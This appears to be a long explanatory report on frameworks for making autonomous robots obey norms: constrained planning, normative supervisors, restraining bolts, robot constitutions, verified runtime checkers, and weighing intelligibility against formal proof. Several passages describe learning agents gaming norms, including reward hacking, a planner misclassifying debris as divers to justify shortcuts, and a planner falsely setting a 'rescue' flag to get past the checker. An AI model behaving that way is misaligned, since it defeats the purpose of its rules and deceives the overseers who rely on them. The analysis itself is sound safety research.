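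For forbidden states, the condition is T(s, a, f) × μ(s, a) = 0, where T(s, a, f) is the probability that action a in state s leads to the forbidden state f. μ(s, a) is the expected number of times the robot takes that action in that state, with later occasions counting for less. The product is zero only if the action cannot lead to f or the robot never takes it. Because the condition is linear in μ, linear programming can solve the problem. Svegliato and colleagues also wrote a principle that limits the total expected penalty for neglected duties, and another that allows only actions that a chosen human exemplar has taken in the same state.

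The program is guaranteed either to return a policy that satisfies the principle in the model or to report that no such policy exists. Optimizing rewards, by contrast, always produces a best policy, even if that policy is bad. Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein (2021), in *Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities*, consider the report that no policy exists an advantage, because it makes developers reconsider whether an autonomous system is the right solution.

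Svegliato and colleagues stress that the guarantee is only as good as the model and the norms. If the model leaves out currents, the robot can still drift into the reserve. If it includes them on every route, the only permitted policy may again be to stay in harbour. A limit on expected penalties also constrains only the average, so "at most one lapse per trip in expectation" allows nine trips with no lapses followed by one trip with ten.

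The method does let designers measure how much value the machine loses by obeying before it goes into service. The price of morality is the largest such loss in any state, compared with the best unrestricted policy. In simulated drives across a city, a ban on driving above the speed limit led to a loss of 15–20%. Extending the ban to driving at the limit among heavy pedestrian traffic raised the loss to 21–28%. Imitating exemplars who also avoided highways and crowded places led to a loss of 30–94%, depending on the trip.

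In a usability test, seven experts in planning and robotics built the same self-driving car twice, once by changing its reward and once by stating duties and a tolerance. The car was allowed to break a speed rule at most once in expectation and never to drive fast among heavy pedestrian traffic. With duties, all seven produced a car that met the requirements by the fastest permitted route, taking 24 minutes on average to build it. With rewards, they took 45 minutes on average, and most of the cars were too slow or broke the rules. The sample is small, and the requirements already had the form that the duties method accepts. But the difference fits the arithmetic of the reserve, since people who work with rewards have to find the right penalty by trial and error.

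The method does less for intelligibility. In another simulation by Nashed and colleagues, a car with right of way had to decide whether to let others merge. Its principle was to choose the action with the best total result for all the other drivers, within a tolerance. With a tolerance below 1.8 the car always made way, between 1.8 and 3.8 its choice depended on the situation, and above 3.8 it never made way. An officer could understand the principle perfectly and still not know which of these ways a car would behave. Nashed and colleagues say that it is still hard to predict exactly which policy a principle will produce.

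### Norms as a filter on actions

Often nobody knows the probabilities, so the robot has to learn by trial and error. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) uses a normative supervisor, a separate program that checks a learning agent's actions against explicit norms. At each step, the supervisor turns the situation into facts, adds the norms in a defeasible deontic logic, and runs a theorem prover to find which actions the norms forbid. The agent then picks the best remaining action. If the norms forbid every action, the supervisor recommends the actions that violate them least.

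Neufeld tested this on a tiny version of Pac-Man, in which the player eats food pellets in a maze and avoids a ghost. After the player eats a special pellet, the ghost turns blue and the player can eat it for 200 extra points. The norms required Pac-Man to be benevolent, defined eating a person as not benevolent, and defined eating a blue ghost as eating a person. The prover had to combine all three to derive the ban on eating blue ghosts. Neufeld also used the prover during training, penalizing the agent for each forbidden action and scoring these penalties separately from the game.

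| Agent | Games won | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 68.5% | 0.851 |
| Ordinary training, with filter | 46.6% | 0 |
| Penalties in training | 82.0% | 0.142 |
| Penalties in training, with filter | 86.3% | 0.001 |

The filter alone stopped the agent from eating ghosts but ruined its play. Neufeld compares it to a car that detects a private road only at the gate and then has to turn back. With penalties alone, the agent learned to plan around the ban but still ate about one ghost every seven games. Combining the two worked best. The remaining 0.001 ghosts eaten per game came from collisions at the very moment Pac-Man ate the special pellet, when the filter had no forbidden action to block.

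Those collisions show the limits of the guarantee. The agent never takes an action that the prover can show to be forbidden in the current situation, as long as it has a permitted alternative and the list of facts is right. The guarantee doesn't cover what happens after the action. For the penalties, Neufeld proves that their size doesn't affect which policies count as ethical, meaning those with the best possible compliance score. Changing the penalty multiplies every policy's score by the same positive number, so the same policies stay best. But the proof describes the ideal policy, and the agent that ate a ghost in one of every seven games evidently hadn't reached it.

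Norms that apply only after a breach also cause problems. Suppose the search robot can hold its position, surface or dive. It ought to hold, and if it doesn't, it ought to surface. Since it can do only one thing at a time, the duty to hold makes both surfacing and diving forbidden. The robot receives the same penalty for each, so the penalty doesn't teach it that surfacing is better.

### Restraining bolts

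A restraining bolt, named after the device that keeps droids obedient in *Star Wars*, handles norms about sequences of events. In *Foundations for Restraining Bolts*, De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues (2018) rewarded a learning agent for satisfying temporal-logic formulas. A small state machine tracks each formula, and the agent learns from both its surroundings and the states of these machines. For the search robot, one machine could record that the robot has entered the reserve and has not yet reported.

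An agent rewarded for compliance can collect more reward by prolonging its mission, since it satisfies a norm such as "if you enter, report" for as long as it does not enter. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024) therefore penalised violations instead in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*. Their restraining bolts can also handle norms that apply after a breach, because each norm has its own formula and penalty.

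Designers still had to guess the penalties. *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2025) presented an algorithm that takes a ranking of the norms and calculates the smallest penalties that enforce it. The test case was a simulated merchant who gathers wood and ore to sell. The merchant's most important norm was to reach the market before sunset, and the next was to avoid places where bandits attack. The only way to the market led through one such place. The algorithm set the penalties at 15.5 for missing the market and 57.5 for entering a dangerous place. The merchant then went through the dangerous place on the way to the market but avoided a second one that offered more goods.

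The more important norm has the smaller penalty, presumably because selling goods already gives the merchant a reason to go to the market. A reviewer who inferred the norms' priorities from the penalties would get them backwards. The ranking shows the priorities directly, while the penalties can be interpreted only alongside a particular environment and task reward.

According to the theorem for this method, a policy that is optimal under the calculated penalties has the lowest possible expected, discounted number of violations of the top norm. Among the policies that achieve this, it has the lowest number for the second norm, and so on, with the task last. Discounting means that later violations count for less. If each step counts 1% less than the one before, a single violation at the start counts as 1, while a hundred in a row from step 500 count as about 0.4, so the policy with a hundred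 violations would rank as better. A buyer should ask for the discount rate, the length of a mission and the plain count of violations in tests.

Calculating the penalties for the merchant's two norms took about two and a half hours and up to 256 GB of memory. Changing norms later is easier, because the agent learns a separate score for each norm and can ignore a suspended one without retraining. In another test, the merchant obeyed a ban on cutting wood until an exception came into force after 15 steps, then cut one tree and obeyed the ban again.

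Calculating the penalties exactly is impractical for large problems, so in 2026 Neufeld and colleagues searched for them by training agents with many different settings and counting violations in sample games. They tried 100 settings for each list of norms and trained five agents per setting. The longest training runs took about five hours of processor time, so one list could take 2,500 hours. With this method, agents can learn from raw images of a larger Pac-Man maze. When the only norm was a ban on eating ghosts, the number eaten fell from about 3.6 a game to less than 0.01, and the average score fell from about 1,500 to 840. These rates were measured, and the 2025 theorem does not apply to them.

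Learning agents can also obey a norm in a way that defeats its purpose. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, calls this norm avoidance and compares it to reward hacking, in which an agent earns reward without doing what the designer wanted. Suppose the search robot may enter the reserve only during a rescue, and its own software decides whether a rescue is under way. Training could then favour software that misclassifies floating debris as divers, because each error lets the robot take a shortcut through the reserve without breaking the norm as written. Alcaraz proposes ways to reduce the problem in training and leaves formal guarantees for future work.

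### Written rules for language models

The same uncertainty about what training has produced affects language models that control robots. Their operators usually state the norms in ordinary prose, in a document often called a constitution. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) describes how to write one automatically. Models that process text and images generate undesirable situations, write rules to counter them, and condense those rules. A further step amends the rules using difficult cases, which tends to make them more general.

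The paper also introduced ASIMOV, a benchmark for semantic safety, which depends on what things are and what people do with them. Collision software can stop a robot arm from hitting a jug, but recognising that the jug contains bleach and should not go next to the drinks takes semantic knowledge. The researchers scored models and constitutions by their alignment rate, the share of judgements that agree with the benchmark's. Amending a constitution could raise this rate, whether a person or a model had written the original.

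Constitutions do very well on relevance and expressiveness, since a team can include any norm that people can put into words. They are also easy to change. However, an alignment rate is an average over test cases. A hypothetical robot that agrees with people 99% of the time and makes 500 judgements a day will get about five wrong every day, and the team can't tell from the rate which ones. Testing can put an upper limit on how often a rare failure happens, but it takes many trials. To be 95% confident that a failure happens less than once in a thousand cases, a team needs about 3,000 trials without one. The result applies only to situations like those in the trials, and a new version of the model or the constitution requires new trials.

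A robot's constitution is written in plain English, but reading it isn't enough to predict what the robot will do. In a mission graph, the rules are the program, so anyone who works through them correctly will get the robot's actual decision. A constitution is only one input to a network, whose decision also depends on the camera image, the order and everything it learned in training. Two people who agree on what "keep a safe distance from divers" means can still be wrong about what the network will do with it. Explicit norms with numerical penalties have the same problem. In the larger Pac-Man maze, Neufeld and colleagues required the player to eat a ghost early in the game and, as a lower priority, not to eat ghosts at all. They trained agents with two standard learning algorithms, using the same norms and penalties. One agent broke the more important norm in 3.6% of games and the other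 in 40.6%. The researchers had tuned the penalties for the algorithm that did better, which nobody could have learned from reading the norms.

An evaluator can measure the gap by asking the prediction question from the planted-fault test and running the robot many times on each situation. Some runs should change details that ought not to matter, such as the wording of the order or the colour of the diver's suit. If the robot's decision changes, even a reviewer who understands the rules perfectly could not have predicted it.

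One remedy is to use the language model only for writing rules. In *Principles2Plan* (Zhong, Song and Pagnucco, 2025), an expert gives the system a planning problem and some broad principles, such as privacy. A language model proposes specific rules, the expert reviews and ranks them, and an ordinary planner produces a plan that takes them into account. The rules are therefore explicit, and the language model is no longer used once the robot starts moving. This suits a search that a team can plan on shore, but it is less help to a robot that has to interpret new scenes as they appear.

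### A small checker below a learned planner

For such a robot, the usual compromise is to let a learned planner propose actions and have a small verified program check each one. If the planner proposes "go to the orange object", ordinary software turns this into a route with positions, depths and times. A runtime monitor compares the route with norms written in temporal logic, and the robot moves only if the route passes. Otherwise the planner proposes another action, and after a few failures the robot carries out a fixed safe action, such as surfacing. The governor that applied Asimov's laws was a similar kind of checker. A language model can translate the written rules into logic for the monitor, as long as people check the result before launch.

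The checker has to look far enough ahead. Suppose the robot is 12 m from the reserve, moves at 2 m a second and needs 20 m to stop. A monitor that tests only the next second will approve the move, because the robot will still be 10 m outside, but it is already too late to stop before the reserve. Neufeld mentions earlier work on shields, which address this problem. Engineers use temporal-logic formulas and a simplified model of the surroundings to calculate in advance which moves could lead to an unsafe state, and the shield blocks those moves. The shield therefore depends on the model having accurate stopping distances and currents.

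This design restores provability for the norms in the checker, which is small enough for the proof to finish. The proof covers every proposal the planner could make, however it learned to make them, so the team can replace the planner without proving the norms again. Intelligibility improves only partly, since an officer can read the checker's norms and know what the robot won't do, but not which of the permitted actions it will choose. The design helps least with duties to act, because the checker can only block what the planner proposes.

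The checker also works with a smaller vocabulary than the planner. De Giacomo and colleagues define a restraining bolt so that the agent and the authority restraining it each use their own description of the world. The search robot's planner may be able to recognise nets, air hoses and frightened divers, while its checker may have only position, depth, speed, time and a record of the officer's permissions. The table shows how this affects the six test norms.

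| Norm | Can the checker enforce it? |
|---|---|
| Shipping lane | Yes |
| Permission | Yes, if the officer's answer doesn't pass through the planner |
| Rescue above zone | Only if something other than the planner confirms the rescue |
| After a breach | Only if the checker can steer and send reports itself |
| Harm as a means | No, it has no term for harm |
| Probability limit | Only with a trustworthy estimate from elsewhere |

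Some of the missing terms make the checker too strict. Without a term for a rescue, it will keep the robot out of the reserve while a diver drowns. Others make it too lax, so it will let the robot lower a crate onto a diver's air hose because the position, depth and speed are all within limits. Letting the planner supply the missing facts can destroy the guarantee. If the planner can set "rescue" to true, the norm about the reserve depends on the planner again, and it may learn in training to set that fact whenever a shortcut is useful. A separate detector avoids this, but the team then has to measure how often it is wrong. For the reserve, the officer could confirm each rescue, though this would cause a delay when the robot is out of contact.

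A buyer can find out which norms the checker enforces by replacing the planner in a simulator, once with a planner that picks actions at random and once with a planner that is rewarded for breaking the norms. If the robot breaks a norm with either replacement, compliance with that norm depended on the original planner, and the only evidence for it is that planner's test results.

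## Weighing intelligibility against formal guarantees

A small verified checker provides proof for the norms it can enforce. For the other norms, a team has to decide how to trade intelligibility against proof. Suppose the team has tested four frameworks for the search robot and scored each from 0 to 10 on the five criteria. The scores are invented.

| | Expressiveness | Intelligibility | Provability | Relevance | Usability | Average |
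|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 4 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 7.0 |
| Q | 8 | 4 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 5.6 |
| R | 6 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 5.0 |
| S | 9 | 7 | 1 | 7 | 8 | 6.4 |

P could be a mission graph, which is easy to read and check but limited in what it can express. S could be a language model with written rules, and Q and R could be formal logics that officers find hard to read. P has the best average score. S comes second, even though almost nothing about it can be proved, because its other scores make up for this.

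Analysts call the methods for such choices multi-criteria decision analysis. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), written mainly for British officials, describes the usual procedure. A team sets minimum levels and removes any candidate that another one matches or beats on every criterion. It sets weights only after that, and finishes by varying them.

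### Minimum levels

A floor is a minimum score that a candidate must reach, however well it does on other criteria. The search robot works for hours without contact, so nobody can step in if it heads for the marine reserve. The team might therefore require a provability score of at least 5, which rules out S.

If a team sets a minimum score of 5 on every criterion to be safe, it will rule out all four options. P fails on expressiveness, Q and R on intelligibility and usability, and S on provability. Each minimum therefore needs its own reason.

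Each floor should also state what a framework must do to meet it. "At least 5 for provability" could mean that a program has checked every run of the model against the norms on the reserve and the shipping lane. Otherwise, a supplier can raise its score by proving properties that nobody was worried about. The team should set the floors before it sees any scores, because afterwards anyone who dislikes a candidate can choose a floor that excludes it.

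If the team also required a 5 for intelligibility, Q and R would fail with a 4 each, and P would win without any weights. But twelve reviewers are too few to reliably distinguish a 4 from a 5, so the team should retest Q before dropping it.

### Dominated candidates

Q scores higher than R on expressiveness and provability and the same on the other three criteria. Analysts call this dominance. No set of weights can put R ahead, so the team can drop R without discussing weights.

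This holds only if the scores are right and nothing else matters. If a retest raised R's intelligibility from 4 to 5, Q would no longer dominate it, although R would still need a very heavy weight on intelligibility to win. It would also be premature to drop R if it were much cheaper, because the Government Analysis Function advises keeping costs out of the criteria and comparing them with the benefits at the end.

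A team may have scored usability from the hours that developers spent on training and encoding. If the budget also includes those hours, the team has counted them twice and should remove them from either the score or the budget.

### What a move from worst to best is worth

The overall score is a sum, V = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w₅v₅, where each v is a candidate's score on one criterion and the weights w add up to 1. The weights should reflect how much the candidates differ on each criterion, not just how important people say it is. A supplement to the British Treasury's handbook on public spending, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024), gives the example of choosing a family car. Buyers rightly call safety very important, but if all the cars on their list are about equally safe, it should have a low weight because they can't use it to choose between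 them.

Swing weighting fixes this by basing each weight on the value of moving from the worst level to the best. The officer who approves searches imagines a framework that scores 0 on everything and chooses one criterion to raise to 10. That criterion gets 100 points, and the officer rates the other moves against it. If the officer gives 100 to provability, 80 to intelligibility, 60 to expressiveness, 40 to relevance and 20 to usability, dividing by the total of 300 gives weights of about 0.33, 0.27, 0.20, 0.13 and 0.07. P then scores 7.1, Q 5.9 and S 5.5, so Q has moved ahead of S.

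The officer needs to know what 0 and 10 stand for, and the scores must use those same endpoints. Many teams instead stretch each scale so that the worst candidate gets 0 and the best gets 100. If P and Q are the only candidates left, P gets 0 for expressiveness and 100 for everything else, even though it leads on provability by only one point. If the team then sets weights by importance, with 50% for expressiveness, 40% for provability and 10% for the rest, P and Q tie at 50, and 40 of P's points come from that one-point lead. With the same weights on the original scale, Q wins by 7.2 to 6.0.

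The Government Analysis Function also separates the experts who judge how well each option performs from the people whose preferences set the weights. For the robot, engineers and test reviewers would supply the scores, and the people responsible for the searches would supply the weights. Nobody who built one of the frameworks should supply scores or weights.

### Varying the weights

The weights are rough estimates, so the team should find out how far a weight can move before the winner changes. Suppose expressiveness has weight w and the other four criteria share the rest equally. P then scores 7.75 − 3.75w and S scores 5.75 + 3.25w. They are equal when 7w = 2, so S overtakes P once expressiveness weighs more than about 0.29. If the floor on provability has ruled out S, Q scores 5 + 3w and overtakes P at about 0.41.

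The table repeats the calculation for each criterion, with the other four always sharing the rest equally.

| Weight that changes | S overtakes P | Q overtakes P |
|---|---|---|
| Expressiveness | Above 0.29 | Above 0.41 |
| Intelligibility | Never | Never |
| Provability | Below 0.125 | Never |
| Relevance | Never | Never |
| Usability | Above 0.50 | Never |

Knowing these limits can settle arguments. If the officer wants 0.15 for expressiveness and a developer wants 0.25, they don't need to agree, because P wins either way. At 0.35 the choice depends on the floor, because the team would choose S without it and P with it.

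The team should vary the scores as well. P leads S by three points in total, so S would draw level if its provability score were 4 instead of 1. The worked example in the British supplement accidentally shows how much one score can matter. Changing the weights moves option C ahead of option A, by 83 to 82.5, but C's score on the first criterion also changes from 40 in one table to 80 in the next, without explanation. If it had stayed at 40, A would still have won under the new weights, by 82.5 to 75.

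### What weighted scoring gets wrong

Whatever the weights, ratios between totals mean nothing because the zero on these scales is arbitrary, so only the differences between totals are informative. P's 7.0 is 25% higher than Q's 5.6, but if the scales ran from 10 to 20, the totals would be 17.0 and 15.6, and P's would be only 9% higher.

Equal steps on a test may also differ in value. In the Government Analysis Function's call centre example, going from 80 to 100 calls an hour is worth about 50 points, but going from 180 to 200 is worth only about 10. With expressiveness, the later step may be worth more. For the search robot, going from 38 norms to all 40 may be worth more than going from 20 to 22 if one of the last two is the rescue norm.

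A sum also lets good scores make up for bad ones. Minimum scores limit this, as do outranking methods, which are designed for cases where one criterion can't make up for another. But outranking methods only rank the frameworks, so they can't show whether a better one is worth the extra resources it requires.

The most serious fault of a weighted sum for this choice is that it values each criterion the same regardless of how the others score. The Government Analysis Function warns that this assumption has probably failed when people hesitate over a weight and say "it depends". An officer might well say that the worth of a proof depends on whether anyone has understood the rules that the robot provably follows. A weighted sum gives Q full credit for its proofs, even though its reviewers miss most of the mistakes in what it proves.

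A sum can handle expressiveness and provability, although they look like a similar case because a richer language makes proof harder. That link limits which frameworks anyone can build, but an officer can still say what each criterion is worth. Using both does go against the supplement's advice to choose criteria that don't directly influence each other.

Partly for such reasons, British rules for public spending reject simple scoring and weighting. They allow the fuller method only for narrowing a long list of options, and then require a cost-benefit or cost-effectiveness analysis.

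### One scale for faulty rules and broken rules

Unreadable rules and missing proofs can lead to the same result, a robot that does something the responsible people would have forbidden. A team can therefore compare them as probabilities instead of points. The model here is original to this comparison, not a published one, and nobody has tested it on real systems. It needs three quantities:

- p is the chance that the specification contains a fault when reviewers receive it.
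- d is the chance that the reviewers notice the fault, in which case they correct it.
- v is the chance that the system departs from its specification.

A fault survives review with probability p(1 − d). The robot behaves as people want only if no fault survives and the system follows its specification. Assuming that these are independent, the remaining risk is

1 − (1 − p(1 − d))(1 − v)

Suppose that one specification in ten has a fault. Let d be the chance that review catches the fault, and v the chance that the system departs from its specification. For a system with a complete proof but rules that are hard to read, let d = 0.3 and v = 0. The remaining risk is 0.1 × 0.7, or 7%. For a system with readable rules but only test results, let d = 0.8 and v = 0.02. The risk is 1 − 0.98 × 0.98, or about 4%, so the tested system is safer with these values. The two risks are equal when the tested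 system's v is about 5.1%.

A detection rate of 0.3 is plausible, since in tests by Siu and colleagues, people were wrong more often than right about rules that allowed a loss. But the example depends heavily on its invented numbers, as a few changes show.

| Change | Proved system | Tested system |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0% | 4.0% |
| One specification in a hundred has a fault | 0.7% | 2.2% |
| Reviewers of the tested system notice 50% of faults | 7.0% | 6.9% |
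| Reviewers of the proved system notice 60% of faults | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| The tested system has a 2% chance of departing on each of three missions | 7.0% | 7.8% |

With the other numbers unchanged, the proved system is safer whenever fewer than about 4% of specifications have a fault. Proof is therefore more useful for rules that people have used and corrected for years than for new, untried rules. The fourth row suggests spending money on better review of a proved system, for example by having officers judge sample runs. This would bring its risk down to that of the tested system.

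The last row shows why the team must set a time period. A fault in the specification is there from the first day, but each mission can bring new chances to depart from the specification. A supplier who quotes a failure rate should say whether it covers one mission or the life of the robot.

The model treats all harms as equal, but they may differ. For example, the faults that reviewers miss might mostly make reports late, while departures take the robot into a shipping lane. If a departure does more than about 2.5 times as much harm as a missed fault, the proved system has the lower expected harm, even though it goes wrong more often. The team can check this by multiplying each probability by a rough estimate of the harm.

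Independence matters little in this example. Badly written rules could confuse both the reviewers and the programmers, so the two kinds of failure may occur together. The tested system's risk is then between 2%, if they always coincide, and 4%, if they never do, which is below 7% in either case. Faulty sensors and other problems that the proof doesn't cover make v larger than zero for the proved system too. If they affect both systems equally and independently, they raise both risks without changing which is lower.

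The estimate of d is harder to defend because it usually comes from planted faults, and real ones may be subtler. The value of d may also fall as p falls, because reviewers who have seldom seen a faulty rule expect the next one to be sound. Siu and colleagues suspected that such expectations matter but left open how they combine with the habit of approving. The model also leaves out false alarms, so the team should report them next to d.

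### What people choose when they can't have both

The model can compare two risks, but some people may want to understand a machine for reasons other than safety. Most research on what they would give up for that understanding concerns the trade-off between accuracy and explanation. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) describes two citizens' juries that considered this trade-off in Manchester and Coventry in February 2019. Each jury had 18 members, chosen to resemble the population of England, who spent five days hearing experts and discussing the evidence.

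The jurors chose among three systems in each of four settings. The first explained its decisions fully but was less accurate than a human expert. The second gave partial explanations and was as accurate as the expert, and the third explained nothing but was more accurate. The table gives the jurors' votes.

| Setting | Full explanation | Partial explanation | No explanation, most accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
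| Diagnosing strokes | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Recruitment | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

One juror compared a kidney match to winning the lottery, where the winner doesn't need to know the order in which the balls came out. In recruitment and criminal justice, jurors wanted explanations so people could improve their chances next time and somebody could find bias in the system. Many doubted there was a single best candidate for a job, which made accuracy less meaningful.

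The two juries heard the same evidence, but the Manchester jury split evenly over recruitment while 14 of Coventry's 18 jurors chose the middle system. The witnesses may also have influenced the results. In the medical settings they included people the decisions would affect, such as a patient waiting for a kidney, and in the other two settings they were people who would use the system.

Later experiments found a similar pattern among people acting as buyers. Hunsicker, König and Langer (2025), in *Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts*, asked 468 people to choose a system for an organisation. The options were 75% accurate and fully transparent, 85% accurate and partly transparent, or 95% accurate and opaque. The odds of leaning towards accuracy were nearly twice as high in medicine as in hiring or credit scoring, but the setting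 and other experimental conditions explained only about 4% of the variation in people's choices. Describing a system by its error rate instead of its accuracy lowered people's trust in it but didn't change which system they chose.

People also answer differently when they have to give something up. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people. Participants rated explanation as more than moderately important when asked about it on its own, especially when the stakes were high. When they had to trade it against accuracy on a slider, they leaned towards accuracy, and again more so when the stakes were high. This is good evidence for asking about swings instead of importance, but weaker evidence about how much accuracy people want, because one end of the slider was a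 system "not at all accurate", which hardly anyone would want. The effect of high stakes on the trade was also extremely small when each person saw only one version.

Surveys that compare more than two features also tend to rank performance first. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies*, reviewed 27 studies in which patients, clinicians or members of the public chose between hypothetical medical systems. Effectiveness mattered most in 17 of 30 settings. In *Decision factors for the selection of AI-based decision support systems* (2025), 120 people gave performance a weight of 0.61, effort 0.21 and transparency 0.18 when choosing a system to forecast equipment failures.

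None of these studies offered participants a proof, so the results don't show how people would trade understanding against proof. They do show that a buyer can't use one set of weights from public opinion for every deployment. People who will live with a search robot may judge it more like a medical device or more like a court.

When systems are equally accurate, many people prefer one that reasons as they do. Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, asked 150 Americans to choose among equally accurate systems in 16 domains. In five domains, including military targeting and bail, clear majorities wanted a system that explained itself and reasoned as a thoughtful person would. For a commander, this favours a framework whose rules follow existing procedures over one whose rules are equally correct but unfamiliar.

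Keswani and colleagues also point out that many methods assume people add up weighted factors, although interviews have found many who apply rules with thresholds. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* cites a survey of dermatology patients that is consistent with this. Explanation counted for slightly more than diagnostic accuracy in their choices, and 41.6% said they wouldn't rely on a system if neither they nor their doctor could trace its decisions. For those patients, traceability is a minimum requirement, which a majority vote for the most accurate system would override.

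### Guarantees that no score should buy

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon described a man, Jones, who is trapped in the transmitter room of a television station and is receiving very painful electric shocks. Rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. In *Engineering Moral Machines*, Fisher, List and colleagues use the story to ask whether the right answer depends on how many people are watching. Scanlon thought it doesn't, but a weighted sum always makes the answer depend on the number of viewers. If Jones's pain counts as 1,000 points and each viewer's annoyance as a thousandth of a point, the sum favours leaving Jones there once more than a million people are watching.

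People who treat some guarantees as non-negotiable think that certain norms, like the duty to rescue Jones, can't be traded for lesser benefits. On this view, a better rule editor can't make up for a robot that might lift a crate onto a diver. The law supports this view in some cases, since no amount of convenience makes it legal to attack a hospital ship.

One reply is that any rule can be expressed as a weight if the weight is large enough or if breaking the rule counts as a bad consequence in itself. Fisher and colleagues report that a group of researchers who discussed this at a 2016 seminar saw limits to it. The translation always works if anything may count as a consequence, but it is then of little use for writing a moral theory into a machine.

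A second argument for guarantees is that opponents can exploit rare failures. Tests measure how often the robot fails in ordinary conditions, but an opponent will look for a situation where it fails and then create it. If an enemy finds a false signal that reliably makes the tested system break its rules, v for that mission is close to 1, whatever the test results. Proof is therefore worth much more on a naval mission with an adversary than on a search for wreckage, where nobody is trying to deceive the robot.

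Absolute requirements also have drawbacks. Van der Veer and colleagues argue that a law always entitling everyone to an explanation might go against people's interests where systems that give explanations are less accurate. A law that always required proof could do the same. If the only provable framework couldn't express the exception for rescues, the requirement would put protecting the reserve ahead of rescuing the diver. Fisher and colleagues note that people consider the autopilots on passenger aircraft safe because they avoid accidents in a very high number of cases. Their seminar left open how high that number should be for a machine that makes moral decisions.

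Both sides have a point, and a team can respect both by making provability an absolute requirement for particular norms only. Of the search robot's 40 norms, perhaps three need a guarantee, such as never lifting an object without permission. For the others, the team can accept test results and use the weights to decide. It should write down who chose the three, because that choice matters more than any of the weights.

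This may bring back a candidate that the floor removed. S with a small verified checker beneath it is a new framework, so the team has to score it again. With invented scores of 9 for expressiveness, 7 for intelligibility, 6 for provability, 7 for relevance and 6 for usability, it would pass the floor and tie with P at 7.0. The team would then have to recheck the weights and whether the checker has the terms it needs to enforce those three norms.

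## Auditing a published comparison

A team that relies on a published comparison has to find out what evidence supports each verdict, which it would already know if it had scored the frameworks itself. The 2022 naval paper is a good exercise because its authors propose criteria and then use them to judge their own framework against competing ones.

Brutzman and colleagues present no scores, no test of all the frameworks on the same task, and no study of readers or developers. They discuss six kinds of rival framework in three paragraphs and cite one work for each kind. Judging each kind on all five criteria would take 30 judgements, and the paper contains about ten. For example, they comment on the expressiveness, tractability and intelligibility of answer set programming, but not on how well it fits naval practice or how easily developers can use it.

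| Claim | Evidence in the 2022 paper |
|---|---|
| The naval framework is often as expressive as its rivals, or more so | A description of what a mission graph can state |
| It keeps provability | An account of logical checks on mission plans |
| It appears more relevant to military practice | Its likeness to human command |
| It is more usable | Sea trials of earlier versions, software tools |
| Deontic and action logics do not scale and are hard to deploy | None |
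| Answer set programming may be hard for commanders to read | Only that it represents a lot of detail |
| Reward-based methods lack absolute guarantees | A general argument about rewards |
| Analogical reasoning may fail to retrieve a principle | A general argument about similarity search |

### Expressiveness and two assumptions

The claim about expressiveness is the weakest. In the test with six norms, the mission graph fully expressed only the permission norm, while answer set programming with the event calculus expressed five. Brutzman and colleagues credit the answer set work with reasoning about competing ethical priorities. For their own framework, they assume that the mission plan has already settled such conflicts and that the robot can recognise when it is about to breach a constraint.

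Both assumptions remove difficult parts of the norms before the comparison starts. Suppose a diver gets into trouble in the marine reserve, a case nobody planned for. The search robot detects that going on would break the no-entry constraint, follows the arrow for that result, and perhaps leaves for its next search area. A program that contained the ranking could derive that the rescue comes first. Similarly, the graph is compact partly because it only names the shipping-lane norm and leaves the distances and depths to other software and documents.

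There is a good argument for settling conflicts between duties in the plan. The Naval Postgraduate School says on its project page that naval forces can give only orders that legally culpable humans understand. An officer who will answer for the result should therefore decide between duties before launch, and a navy may not want a robot that weighs them at sea. This supports the framework's relevance to naval command but doesn't make the framework more expressive.

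### Run times for deontic reasoning

Brutzman and colleagues give no run times for the claim that deontic logics don't scale, though some were available. *Automated Reasoning in Deontic Logic* (2014) reports run times for small examples translated into description logic, including one with contrary-to-duty norms. The reasoner Pellet settled each example in 2.3 to 2.5 seconds. Another reasoner, Hyper, took less than 0.05 seconds, or 1.7 to 2.6 seconds including the translation.

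The examples were too small to show how the time grows with the number of norms. But the researchers used a description logic simpler than full OWL 2, the family of languages in which the naval group wrote its ontology, so the worst case for this kind of deontic reasoning is no worse than the worst case for OWL 2. Any objection to deontic logic based on worst cases therefore also applies to the naval ontology.

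The claim is wrong for defeasible deontic logic. Neufeld notes that a program can compute the logic's conclusions in linear time, so if 40 norms took a hundredth of a second, 4,000 similar norms would take about one second. In practice, a prover used the logic to check the Pac-Man agent's options at every step.

The claim is fairer for richer logics. The Rensselaer group's calculus is undecidable, and logics of "seeing to it that" have only recently acquired basic tools. *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics* (2024) presents the first proof searches that are certain to finish for such logics with several agents, but leaves writing and testing theorem provers based on them to future work. Nobody had yet established whether a procedure that always finishes exists for various versions that include time. This gap matters for a robot that must leave a zone and then report,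 because it needs some way to represent time.

*Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (2019) describes LogiKEy, a set of tools for writing a deontic logic in a general proof assistant and testing norms in it. A team can check whether its norms are consistent, look for counterexamples and see how the results depend on the logic. For instance, "ought to report" and "ought not to report" contradict each other in some logics, while others tolerate such conflicts. LogiKEy makes deontic logic easier to use for designing and testing norms, but to deploy those norms on a vehicle, a team would still have to build the system that runs there.

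### Answer sets, rewards and analogies

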